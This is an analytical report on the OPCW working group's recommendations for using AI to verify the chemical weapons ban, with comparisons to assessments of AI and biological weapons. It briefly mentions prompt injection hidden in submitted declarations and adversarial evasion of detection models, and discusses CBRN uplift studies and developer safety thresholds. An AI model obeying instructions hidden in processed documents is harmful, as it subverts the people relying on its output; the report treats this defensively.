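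A shortage of money will limit what the OPCW can do next. Arias described the financial constraints on international organisations as severe. Some member states paid late in 2025, so the OPCW had to take €3 million from its reserves and narrowly avoided taking more. It carried out 200 industry inspections that year and planned 210 for 2026, but Arias warned that rising costs, poor security and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing them. A member state could fairly object to spending on AI if that meant fewer inspections.

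The measures against misuse are among the cheapest on the list, however. One adviser and a few colleagues could probably compile a first vendor list, write to the companies and organise a workshop on indicators. An AI system for processing declarations would cost far more; the group noted that similar systems elsewhere had needed substantial initial investment. The budget alone is therefore unlikely to explain the slow start on misuse. That work also depends on companies that are not obliged to reply to the OPCW, whereas it is clear who inside the organisation would be responsible for software that the Secretariat uses itself.

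## How far can AI help to verify the ban?

The working group devoted more than half of its findings to AI that the Secretariat would use itself. This matched the expectations of Fernando Arias, who wrote in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) that the group would help the organisation bring AI into its activities, before mentioning the risks. It is also the part of the subject that the OPCW controls, because it can change how its own staff read a declaration or identify a sample.

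### Declarations that staff type in by hand

States have sent declarations to The Hague since 1997, but the Secretariat still lacks the machine-readable data it would need to search them for patterns. According to the OPCW report, about 90 states submit declarations, in six languages. Nearly a third of these states use non-standard formats, such as printouts, handwriting or assorted electronic files, and staff have to type in the contents. Declarations can range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. The archives also hold unscanned paper records and poor old scans.

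Typing takes time and causes errors, which can look like breaches of the rules. If a typist at the Secretariat enters 100 kg of an exported chemical as 1,000 kg, the figure no longer matches the importer's, and the Secretariat may ask both governments to explain a discrepancy caused by its own error.

### What the proposed system would do

Suppose a state sends 300 printed pages in Spanish. Under recommendation 7, the declaration would go through four stages:

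1. Software converts the pages into text and translates them into English. A person with a professional command of both languages checks the translation.
2. The software picks out the relevant facts, such as the chemical, the quantity and the trading partner, and puts each into its own field.
3. An expert compares the fields with the original, corrects any mistakes in the extraction and approves the record.
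4. The record goes into a secure database, with a log of who checked it, who approved it and who has looked at it since.

Staff could then search the database by meaning as well as by exact words. This matters because one compound can have several names, even in a single language.

The group insisted that the system keep every declaration as the state submitted it, including the errors. Suppose a factory that has reported about 10 tonnes a year reports 1,000. Somebody has probably added two zeros by mistake, but the declaration is a formal statement by a government, and the figure could be true. If a program silently corrected it, evidence needed for verification would be lost. The system should therefore record 1,000 and flag it, so that the Secretariat can ask the state.

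The third stage limits how much time the system can save. If the software reads 99 per cent of 10,000 entries correctly, 100 are wrong, and nobody knows which. Checking all 10,000 is quicker than typing them but still slow. Confidence scores, which estimate how likely each entry is to be correct, would let the expert concentrate on the doubtful ones, but the expert would then miss errors in entries with high scores. The group proposed starting with a small set of declarations under close supervision, and setting an error rate above which staff would review the whole process. Such a trial would show how reliable the scores are.

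All of this would have to run on the isolated network that the OPCW already uses for its most sensitive information, or possibly in a highly secure private cloud. On the isolated network, the OPCW could use only models it can install on its own machines, not those that companies offer solely over the internet. The group also warned of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI model in the material it processes. Declarations come from outside the OPCW, so even an isolated system would need to screen what goes into it.

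### The example of the nuclear inspectors

The group used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, as its model. The IAEA's inspectorate also receives reports from governments in many formats and has to keep them secret. Paul Schneeweiss of the IAEA described the agency's AI tools at the group's September 2025 meeting, according to the OPCW summary.

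A program extracted data to help staff who enter reports by hand, and a person checked the result. Other staff used AI daily to transcribe, translate and sort public information. A tool for reading complicated site maps was still in development. The IAEA had only prototypes for spotting new buildings in satellite images, and was developing others to pick out important moments in surveillance recordings. Schneeweiss saw AI's potential in doing easy tasks more efficiently rather than in doing things people can't.

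That modest claim supports recommendation 7 better than recommendation 8, which asks the Secretariat to look for other uses, such as finding anomalies, analysing images taken from a distance and mining public data. The IAEA's experience shows that an inspectorate can run such tools securely. It is weaker evidence of how much they help, because the group did not report error rates or how many hours the tools saved. Chemical declarations may also be harder for the software, because they cover far more substances than nuclear inspectors follow, many with long and similar names.

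### Eighteen real problems in 117 flags

Once the data are in order, software could compare them. The group's main example was finding mismatches between trading partners' figures. In a hypothetical case, 20 of 2,000 trade records contain a real problem, and a tool catches 90 per cent of those 20 but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 1,980.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
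| Real problem | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No problem | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 117 | 1,883 | 2,000 |

The tool classifies 95 per cent of all records correctly, but only about 15 per cent of its flags point to real cases. As with the toxicity models, false flags outnumber real ones because real cases are rare. A legitimate shipment can be falsely flagged, for example, if it leaves one country in December and reaches another in January, and so appears in different years' declarations.

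Somebody therefore has to check each flag before the OPCW writes to a government. If each check takes three hours, 117 flags take 351 hours, or about nine weeks of one person's time. Checking all 2,000 records the same way would take more than three years, so the tool makes a thorough search practical. But for an office that wasn't already doing such a search, the tool adds nine weeks of work.

The Secretariat could set the tool to flag fewer records. If it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the innocent records and still caught 18 problems, there would be about 38 flags, nearly half of them real. But a stricter setting usually misses more problems too. The OPCW's managers should decide openly whether to accept six more missed problems in return for 80 fewer false alarms, instead of leaving this policy decision to a programmer.

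The two missed records are harder to deal with because nobody knows they exist. An inspector who checked 100 of the unflagged records at random would have only about a one in ten chance of finding either one. A more practical check is to plant known errors in a test set and count how many the tool finds, which is close to the group's advice to compare the system's results with reference data. Planted errors can also test the reviewers, who may start to dismiss real errors after a month in which five out of every six flags were false alarms.

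Governments also have to trust the process, because the data are theirs. The group wanted the OPCW to give member states a full account of where it uses AI and who oversees it. India (2026) took note of the recommendations at the Executive Council in March and said it looked forward to consultations among states on how to implement them. The European Union (2026) also wanted outside experts and civil society to contribute. They could test the system on invented declarations without seeing real ones, which are closed to outsiders.

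### Identifying a substance that is in no library

Inspectors and laboratories identify most chemicals by their spectra. A mass spectrometer, for example, breaks molecules into charged fragments and sorts the fragments by mass. Software then compares the resulting pattern, or spectrum, with a library of known spectra. If the substance isn't in the library, the comparison fails.

AI can help by predicting a molecule's spectrum from its structure, which lets a laboratory build a library of spectra for substances that nobody has measured. It can also suggest structures that might have produced a measured spectrum. The OPCW report says predicted libraries could extend coverage from thousands of known compounds to millions of hypothetical ones.

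A larger library also produces more wrong matches. If a measured spectrum has a one in 100,000 chance of resembling that of any given wrong molecule, a false match is unlikely in a library of 5,000 entries, but a library of five million would produce about 50. The entries would also be predictions, which would probably be less reliable for unfamiliar molecules, as predictions of toxicity are. A match with a predicted spectrum would therefore justify further investigation but be a poor basis for accusing a state.

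The group largely accepted this. In Recommendation 9, it asked the Secretariat to evaluate existing models and develop new ones only where necessary. It wanted the OPCW's designated laboratories, which are approved to analyse samples, to help check the models against reference standards. Until a laboratory has a real reference sample to compare with, such a model is probably most useful for producing a short list of candidate chemicals, which can save chemists days when they don't know where to start.

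### Combining sensors

A detector in the field has to work faster than a laboratory, and it often raises false alarms. Combining detectors helps if they measure different properties and so tend to fail for different reasons. If each of two detectors raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of tests, and their errors are unrelated, both will do so in only 0.25 per cent. But if each catches 90 per cent of real releases, requiring both to agree catches only 81 per cent. These figures no longer hold if the same smoke or humidity causes errors in both detectors.

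AI can improve on a simple rule that both detectors must agree. A program can combine the raw signals, or weight each detector's result by its known error rate, as a European Union project called EU-SENSE did to estimate the level of a chemical threat. It can also learn to rely less on one type of sensor when the air is dry. However, some of the group's most impressive results came from other fields. In one, a system that combined gas sensors with thermal images distinguished real fires from e-cigarette vapour without error. That is encouraging, but e-cigarette users are not trying to fool the alarm, as someone breaking the ban might.

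The group warned that somebody who understood a detection model could design a dangerous substance that the model would classify as harmless. It gave no case of this happening outside research, and the attacker would still have to overcome the practical difficulties of making the substance. Ordinary error is more likely, for instance when a model trained on clean laboratory samples is used on samples contaminated with mud or diesel fumes. The same precautions help against both problems. Inspectors can use a second method that works on a different principle, treat a negative result from a model as provisional, and send samples to a laboratory when a mistake would have serious consequences. The OPCW would also need to protect the training data, since anyone who could alter them could cause the model to make mistakes.

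### The AI Research Challenge

The OPCW has paid for some research itself. In July 2024, it launched an AI Research Challenge worth €260,000 (OPCW, 2024). Research teams had until 16 August to propose ways of using AI to carry out the Convention, and the OPCW offered four one-year contracts of up to €65,000 each. Each contract might pay for one junior researcher, so the OPCW was funding early trials rather than finished products.

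*Enhance OPCW's ability to detect and respond* (2025) names the four winners and the two funders, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The University of Alberta in Canada took on *Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds* (2025), which should give the OPCW a reference library for recognising known and unknown agents. That library would need the same protection as the map of possible agents in recommendation 14.

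The Korea Military Academy's *Building a big data repository of organophosphorus compound toxicities and vapour pressures* (2025) was intended to help inspectors plan missions and protect themselves. Organophosphorus compounds are a large family that includes many pesticides and the main nerve agents.

The other two projects are about forensics, which tries to establish where a chemical came from and how someone made or stored it. *Developing AI-based models for automatic identification of scheduled chemicals* (2025) describes work by TNO, a Dutch research organisation, on identifying these chemicals and extracting clues to their origin. *Using existing open-source data, developing AI tools* (2025) describes how Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory used public data to look for chemical signatures that would help in comparing samples. If two samples from different attacks share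 a signature, they may have the same source. Comparing samples could be the most valuable use of all, because a state that denies an attack will find it harder to explain away a link to its own stocks.

The teams had to deliver their final reports by the end of 2025. In March 2026, the working group gave no results from them and wrote that the challenge "will provide a wealth of information". In April, OPCW slides listed using the challenge's outcomes as a task under recommendation 9. The Secretariat had said in OPCW's *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Safety and Security Management* (2025) that the finished projects would demonstrate the technical feasibility of using AI in its work. That claim was premature because the projects could also fail, and a failure would be worth publishing.

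Independent checks would also be useful because Keunhong Jeong, the working group member whose papers the group cited, took part in the Korean project and belonged to the Scientific Advisory Board. Members of the Board helped to judge the proposals. The OPCW could reassure readers by explaining how it handled this overlap. None of the four projects tested the processing of declarations, so the group's most detailed proposal still rests mainly on the IAEA's example.

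### Specialists, a chatbot and training

The OPCW needs people who can build and question these systems, so in Recommendation 10 the group asked the Secretariat to hire data scientists and software engineers. The group also wanted basic AI training for everyone, and advanced training for five to ten of the OPCW's existing experts. Training those experts is sensible, because a programmer may not notice that a result makes no chemical sense.

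Recommendation 13 is for a chatbot on the isolated network, modelled on one the IAEA uses. It would translate and summarise documents, draft emails and answer inspectors' questions about equipment and chemical processes. A wrong answer about a detector could put an inspector in danger, whereas a poor summary of a meeting does little harm. The group said a person should check the chatbot's output before anyone uses it for operations. An inspector in a protective suit can't easily do that, so the chatbot would be safer to use when preparing for a mission than during one.

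Recommendations 11 and 12 cover simulated training. Inspectors wearing headsets could practise in an abandoned factory or among old munitions, at no risk and as often as they liked. AI would vary the scenario and play the other people in it. In one system, a simulated witness gives wrong answers if the trainee asks questions aggressively. Headsets make some people sick, and they cannot reproduce the heat and weight of real equipment or the fear of a real agent. The group therefore wanted inspectors to keep training with live agents.

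### What nobody declared

A program that checks declarations can find only problems that show up in the declarations. It can detect that two trading partners' figures differ, or that a factory's output has jumped. If both partners leave out the same shipment, their figures still match. Such a program would also have missed the aerial bombs that Syria's former government never declared, and would miss compound X from the earlier example.

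Deliberate cheating is also hard to train a model to detect, because known cases of states falsifying their declarations are rare. Developers can instead train a model to flag anything unusual, but it will mostly find careless mistakes. A government that is hiding something has every reason to submit consistent, unremarkable figures, while an honest government with a disorganised office may look very suspicious. Finding the mistakes is still useful, because cheating is harder to conceal when declarations contain fewer errors.

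AI may help more with information from outside the declarations. Software can go through far more satellite images, trade records and news reports than a person can, and might notice a new building at a site that no state has declared. But an image cannot show what people are making inside, and public sources can contain fakes. The working group gave the more limited example of using satellite images to judge the terrain and access at a place that inspectors already planned to visit.

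Even with a good lead, inspectors could not enter an undeclared site against a government's wishes unless a member state demanded a challenge inspection.

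## How do the risk judgements compare with those on AI and biological weapons?

Experts on AI and biology have asked many of the same questions as the OPCW's working group, and they have more evidence. AI developers and biosecurity researchers usually rank biological risks above chemical ones, mainly because a disease, unlike a chemical, can spread around the world. That is a good reason to fear a pandemic more than a nerve agent attack. But many biological weapons would not cause a pandemic, and the size of the worst case does not show which kind of attack is more likely.

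### What the National Academies asked and found

The closest counterpart to the working group's report is the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), published a year earlier. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for such a study. A committee of experts asked whether AI tools trained on biological data, such as DNA sequences and protein structures, could help someone design an agent that would cause an epidemic or pandemic. The committee reviewed published research and held three public meetings between August and October 2024. It used no classified information and did not try to judge whether anyone was planning an attack. It considered general-purpose chatbots only as possible future assistants for operating specialised tools.

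The committee considered three tasks. AI tools could already design toxins, poisons of the kind that living things make, but the committee expected any harm to stay local. Making an existing pathogen more dangerous was harder. Tools could model some features linked to virulence (how badly a pathogen harms its host), but these traits depend on many genes, the host and the environment. The available data were also patchy and often wrong. No existing tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so.

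The coronavirus shows why the lack of data was such an obstacle. Scientists had deposited more than 15 million genome sequences of the virus by the time of the study, but they had measured properties such as resistance to antibodies for only a small fraction of them. A model cannot learn what a sequence does if nobody has measured its effects. Chemical weapons data have a similar gap, since very little public information exists about the newest nerve agents in Schedule 1.

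Somebody would still have to make and test any design. The National Academies committee called this a bottleneck that AI design tools do not remove, though the committee thought that better automated laboratories might ease it.

The finding about viruses has become outdated the fastest. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a paper from June 2026, reports that researchers have since used AI models to help generate new genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. This has raised concern that similar methods could work for small viruses with pandemic potential. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and predicting how a virus would spread among people is a separate, harder problem. Still, the committee had said that the risk would need to be reassessed if a model could predictably generate new working viruses.

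### The two sets of findings side by side

| Point | Biology committee, 2025 | Chemistry working group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can AI help design agents that cause epidemics? | How does AI affect the Convention, for good and ill? |
| Tools covered | Specialised biological tools | Specialised chemical tools, automated laboratories and, more briefly, language models |
| Designing poisons | Possible now for toxins | Possible now, judging by predicted toxicity |
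| Likely scale of harm | Local for toxins, potentially worldwide for a new virus | No estimate |
| Harder tasks | Changing pathogens: limited. New viruses: not yet possible | Planning a synthesis: AI lowers the barriers |
| Making the agent | Still a bottleneck | Automation may reduce the need for skill; no clear statement of what stays hard |
| Probability of an attack | No estimate | No estimate |

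The two groups agree most closely on toxins, which fall within both their subjects. The Convention bans toxic chemicals regardless of their origin, so a toxin can be a chemical weapon as well as a biological one, and two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, are listed in Schedule 1. Both groups concluded that AI can already propose dangerous molecules of this kind, and the biology committee added that the damage would probably be limited.

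The judgements differ most on production. The biology committee said plainly that the tools it studied do not remove the production bottleneck, while the working group described how AI might reduce the need for skill but did not say which obstacles would remain. They differ partly because the committee excluded chatbots, the tools most likely to help someone stuck on laboratory work. Its reassurance therefore applies to protein-design software but not to general-purpose models.

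Other biological assessments have looked at those general-purpose models, or at what might happen as biology becomes easier. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that models had first matched experts on open-ended biology and chemistry questions in 2024 and had since passed them by up to 60 per cent. Groff-Vindman, Trump and colleagues (2025), in *The convergence of AI and synthetic biology*, expected AI to "dramatically lower the skill threshold" for engineering living things. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, argued that developers should test first for abilities that could lead to pandemics. All three groups were more alarmed than the National Academies' committee, though only the British institute based its view on its own tests.

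### Why biology usually ranks higher

An attacker who wants to poison twice as many people with a chemical needs roughly twice as much and has to deliver it to all of them. A virus copies itself inside its victims, who then infect others. If each patient infects two more, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection and more than a million in the twentieth. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or avoid each other, but a bad one can still reach every country.

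Even a very small chance of a pandemic can outweigh a much larger chance of a chemical attack. Suppose a chemical attack that kills 100 people happens once every ten years on average, causing an average of ten deaths a year. A deliberate pandemic that killed ten million people would cause fewer deaths a year only if it happened less than once in a million years. These figures are invented, but nobody could show that deliberate pandemics are that rare.

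The ability of biological agents to multiply also affects how much an AI model can contribute. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that biological threats begin with naturally abundant materials, and that a lack of laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for beginners. A model can supply some of the knowledge they lack. A chemical weapon also requires bulk ingredients and somewhere to process them, which a model can't provide.

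These arguments are strong for diseases that pass from person to person, but they do not apply to all of biology. The National Academies committee noted that many pathogens that states developed as weapons, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, do not spread readily between people. Unlike a nerve agent, anthrax bacteria can be grown from a small sample, but an attacker would still have to expose every victim directly. Pannu and colleagues likewise described toxins and non-transmissible pathogens as "self-limited". It is therefore more useful to separate weapons by whether they spread by themselves than by whether they are biological or chemical, because many biological agents, like chemical ones, do not.

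Many attackers would also not want a weapon they can't control. A government at war, or a group that claims to fight for a particular people, could easily harm its own side with an epidemic. That risk reduces the number of people who would try a biological attack, but it does little to deter groups that want as many deaths as possible, such as Aum Shinrikyo, which pursued biological weapons as well as sarin.

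Some specialists also doubt that a lack of skill offers much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. If they are right, the danger is greater than many people assume, but less of it depends on AI, because a determined beginner could learn those skills without it. Their argument cannot be assumed to apply to chemistry, since Aum had trained chemists and still failed at large-scale production.

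### Why chemistry still deserves attention

The best argument for worrying about AI in chemistry is that people keep using chemical weapons. Iraq used them against Iran and against Kurdish civilians in the 1980s, and Syria's armed forces used them in the country's civil war. Assassins used nerve agents in Kuala Lumpur in 2017 and Salisbury in 2018. By contrast, the National Academies committee described deliberate biological events as rare.

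This record shows that some people want chemical weapons and can get them. It is weaker evidence about AI, because none of these attackers needed it. The states had their own chemists, and terrorists have mostly used ordinary industrial chemicals. But if AI makes the work easier, known governments and groups might take advantage of it. It is much less clear who would use AI to make a pandemic weapon.

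People also argue that the materials for chemical weapons are more common than those for biological weapons. This is true of industrial chemicals such as chlorine, but AI matters least in attacks with those. The ingredients for nerve agents are harder to get, partly because governments control trade in them. Many pathogens occur in nature, so biological materials are not scarce in general. Availability varies so much between agents that the comparison does not favour either field overall.

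A third argument is that small molecules are easier for AI to model than living things. The biologists agree. The National Academies committee cited the 2022 drug-design experiment and said designing an agent that spreads is more complicated than designing a toxic molecule. A virus has to enter cells, copy itself, survive the immune system and reach a new host, and current models capture little of this. A small molecule has to do less, and drug companies have spent decades measuring how such molecules behave.

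Although molecules are easier to design for chemical weapons than biological agents are for biological ones, the task is still difficult. The committee pointed out that a useful small molecule has to be possible to make, get through the body's barriers and act on the right target. Tools could satisfy one or a few such requirements at a time, but satisfying any number of them together remained an unsolved problem. An attacker also gains less from a new design in chemistry than in biology, because known chemical agents are already deadly enough. AI may therefore be better at designing chemical weapons than biological ones, but make less difference to whether anyone can use them.

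The worst case is more severe for biological weapons, but chemical attacks are probably more numerous. Whether AI changes biology or chemistry more is a separate question, and the evidence on it is very uneven.

### What biologists have measured

Biology researchers have run controlled trials comparing people who use an AI model with people who do not. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for rebuilding a virus. Four of the 77 with access to language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet.

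There were too few successes to prove that AI does not help. The results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it would have been, or raising it to 2.6 times that rate. AI may have helped with one task, growing cells. Among the people who stayed for the full study, 80 per cent of the AI group managed it, against 63 per cent of the others. The models dated from mid-2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues later found that newer ones give much better advice on the same work.

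AI makes a much clearer difference to tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. On a test of practical virology questions, beginners with AI scored about 28 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for those without it. The British institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write workable instructions for recovering a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute checked such instructions in a laboratory, and also reported that beginners given AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

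The studies conflict partly because they differ in design. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results of such trials depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they do, and that decision-makers often overlook this. A motivated group with a year to work may do much better than volunteers with a few weeks.

Biologists also have numerical forecasts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people is. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of leading virologists at solving laboratory problems. These are opinions about something that has hardly ever happened, so the exact figures deserve little trust. But they show that the experts thought AI could multiply the risk several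 times, whereas the working group's "can" and "may" don't indicate the size of any increase.

### What chemistry has

The best chemical evidence is the Scale AI test that Sehwag described, in which chemistry graduates answered more questions correctly with AI than without it. It resembles the computer-based studies in biology. Comparable to the laboratory research in biology would be a trial in which beginners work in a chemistry laboratory with and without a model, but nobody appears to have published one. Its result would be hard to predict, because in biology large gains on computer-based tasks did not lead to a clear gain in the laboratory with the models of 2025.

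*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It uses a single method to assess whether a model substantially improves a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. By one of its measures, models produced expert-level instructions in all four fields, but people gained substantially only in the radiological one, so neither biology nor chemistry ranked above the other. One measure in one study cannot settle the ranking, but it is evidence against the assumption that AI must help more with biology.

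Much of the remaining evidence comes from knowledge tests. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), every model beat the human experts on a multiple-choice test of hazardous chemistry. The experts scored 43 per cent and the best model 79 per cent. The test's breadth partly explains the low human score, because a specialist in one branch of chemistry will get many questions about the others wrong. It also gives an advantage to a model with a good memory.

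The same developers also treat the two fields differently. For biology, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a study with human participants, as well as tests of the model's knowledge, its ability to act on its own and its willingness to refuse. It concludes that the model adds an immaterial amount to what models that anyone can download already offer. For chemistry, it uses a public multiple-choice test and acknowledges that a high score would not demonstrate any practical ability to make weapons. The report appeared in November 2026, eight months after the working group reported.

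Forecasts about chemistry are rarer too. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack might happen, covering chemical, biological and cyber attacks. No well-known forecast of a chemical attack gives yearly probabilities like the biologists'.

### How much larger is the biological literature?

By a simple count of published studies, biology has about four times as many uplift studies as chemistry. An uplift study measures how much better people do with an AI model than with a baseline, usually the internet alone. The count excludes tests of models working alone, expert ratings without a comparison group, and policy papers. A study that covers both fields counts once in each.

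Eight studies qualify in biology and two in chemistry. The biology studies are the laboratory studies from 2025 and 2026, the computer-based trial, the British institute's work on virus recovery, the Beam study, the four-field comparison, and two 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI. The National Academies committee cited the RAND and OpenAI studies as examples of research on chatbots. The chemistry studies are the Scale AI test and the same four-field comparison.

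The numbers are so small that one new chemical trial would change the ratio of biological to chemical trials from four to one to less than three to one. A fuller search would probably find more biological trials, because more organisations run them. The gap is wider for laboratory trials, of which biology has at least two and chemistry seems to have none.

Funders and governments turned to biology after the COVID-19 pandemic, and researchers then built tests and trials that later studies could reuse. The larger number of papers on biology reflects this attention and does not show that biology is more dangerous than chemistry. The amount of research does affect how confident anyone can be, and almost every claim about AI and practical skill in chemistry rests on less research than the equivalent claim in biology.

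### What the working group borrowed from biology

Because so little chemical research was available, the working group used biological sources for several of the OPCW report's claims about misuse and safeguards. Those passages include only one experiment on the misuse of AI in chemistry, the one from 2022. The group acknowledged that its main source on testing models before release was primarily about biological systems, but it was less clear about its use of biological sources elsewhere.

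The claim that AI may "deskill" complex work relies partly on a review by Groff-Vindman and colleagues, which contains no measurements of what beginners can do. They use "deskill" to mean both that newcomers can do work that once took an expert and that trained staff who trust the software too much lose the habit of checking it. Only the first would help an attacker, while the second is mostly a danger to honest laboratories.

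Their argument also applies to computer-based work in chemistry, since software can suggest reaction conditions much as it suggests DNA sequences. It applies less well to laboratory work. Their examples include robots that pick out bacterial colonies. Once a biologist has the right colony, the bacteria do the rest of the production, whereas a chemist who has found the right reaction still has to scale it up.

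The group also cited the same review for two of its warning signs: requests about scheduled or highly toxic chemicals without a legitimate purpose, and the rapid development of new precursors without an obvious commercial or research reason. The review does not discuss scheduled chemicals or chemical precursors. Both signs are sensible, and an experienced inspector might have proposed them without a source. But a government that adopts them should know that they come from the group's reasoning, and that nobody has tested how often they would detect a real case or wrongly flag an innocent chemist.

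The working group took the idea of testing models before release from Pannu and colleagues, who wanted developers to begin with abilities that could lead to a pandemic because testing for every possible misuse would take too much effort. The method applies to chemistry better than these priorities do, since a developer who followed them strictly might never test for chemical misuse. The working group did not discuss whether Pannu and colleagues' reasons for using the method applied to chemicals.

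Their advice on test design, however, suits chemistry very well. They opposed testing against a fixed list of pathogens, because a list misses new threats and can give a false sense of security. They wanted to test what a model enables somebody to do. The general purpose criterion takes a similar approach, and a test limited to scheduled chemicals would miss compound X.

The advice on reaching scientists is the easiest to transfer from biology to chemistry. The group drew on efforts to teach biologists about the Biological Weapons Convention and on a 2025 workshop about publishing computer models of biological agents. Similar methods could plausibly work for chemists, who also learn professional norms from universities, societies and journals. But even if such efforts made biologists aware of the treaty, that would not show that awareness prevents attacks in either field.

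### Do developers set separate limits for chemistry?

The leading developers discussed earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI, do not. The Beam report and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* give separate results for chemistry, which is an improvement, but a separate score does not oblige a company to act, as a separate limit would.

A practical argument for a shared limit is that many safeguards work the same way in both fields, so a company that applies strict ones because of biology may also protect against chemical misuse. That works only if the safeguards cover chemical requests. A filter trained mainly to recognise questions about viruses could miss a question about a nerve agent.

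A shared threshold also builds in the ranking of biology above chemistry. Anthropic's categories refer to weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, and a company that takes "catastrophic" to mean something like a pandemic may decide that hardly any chemical attack qualifies. A model could then give substantial help to a group like Aum Shinrikyo without reaching the threshold. A separate chemical threshold could be based on a smaller number of casualties and on whether the model helps people produce enough of a chemical to cause them.

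## How do the recommendations and institutions compare with those for biology?

An international body carries out the ban on chemical weapons, and it can send inspectors, analyse samples and ask scientists for advice. Biological weapons are also banned, but there is almost nobody to carry out that ban. Partly for that reason, biosecurity experts have mostly looked to companies to prevent misuse, particularly those that make DNA to order or build AI models.

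### One ban has inspectors and the other does not

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and has 189 member states, four fewer than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its ban depends on purpose, as does the chemical treaty's general purpose criterion. A state may grow anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, concludes that this definition can cope with new technology. It identifies the treaty's critical weakness as the difficulty of proving malicious intent and the resulting lack of verification.

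The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, no designated laboratories and no standing scientific board. A small support unit in Geneva organises meetings and circulates documents. States are supposed to exchange yearly reports on matters such as their high-security laboratories, but nobody checks them. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

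Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a legally binding protocol to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, says the protocol met resistance because of fears that inspectors would expose the commercial secrets of drug and biotechnology companies. That can't be the whole explanation, because chemical companies also have secrets and accept inspections.

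Inspection is also technically harder in biology. Inspectors at a chemical plant can compare the tonnes it made with the tonnes it declared. But a single bacterium that divides every half hour could, with enough food, have about 280 trillion descendants a day later, so a record of how much a laboratory held one day is a poor guide to how much it holds the next. The International Science Council's *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argues that lists of pathogens and inspections of facilities are increasingly inadequate. This is a good reason not to copy the OPCW's routine inspections, but a weaker reason to have no inspectors at all, because inspectors could still ask why a vaccine laboratory had equipment it didn't need for making vaccines.

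### The trial in Trieste

In February 2024, scientists tried out an advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention, with AI as the test case. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, worked with the US National Academies to bring 38 people from 32 countries to Trieste, Italy, for two days. States were considering a two-part body, in which a large open group would gather information and a small group of experts would analyse it. An online meeting in November 2023 had simulated the large group, and the Trieste meeting simulated the small one.

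The InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* reports that participants considered protein design immediately relevant to the treaty, because tools that design medicines could also design toxins. But they noted that AI produces only digital outputs, that making a biological weapon takes laboratories, equipment and skilled people, and that nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop one with AI. They thought traditional biological threats might be easier to carry out, so alarm about AI could distract from more likely dangers.

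Their report is more precise about automation than the OPCW's. It says that robots may "deskill" laboratory work, but that people with engineering and programming skills must keep the robots running. Anyone who wanted to use such a system without help would therefore still need skills, but different ones.

The participants made no recommendations, because the exercise did not call for any. They generally agreed that a temporary working group on AI, of the kind the OPCW uses, might be useful. They also suggested a primer on AI for member states and a regular review of the subject. Otherwise they mostly listed possibilities, some of which conflict. Participants in one breakout discussion concluded that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, while those in another concluded that it could widen it. According to the report, this was because the first discussion had ignored the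 cost of adopting the tools.

The organisers judged the trial a success. It showed that experts from countries as different as Iran, Uganda and the United States could agree on a description of a difficult subject in two days. However, the trial was much easier than a real process would be, because everybody came by invitation, nobody could quote a participant by name afterwards, and no government had to accept an unwelcome finding.

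### Where the negotiations stand

In 2022 the treaty's member states set up a negotiating group in Geneva, whose tasks included designing a permanent science body. The group did not adopt its final report in 2025. Richard Guthrie, who regularly reports on these meetings, noted in December that it would have to reconvene in 2026.

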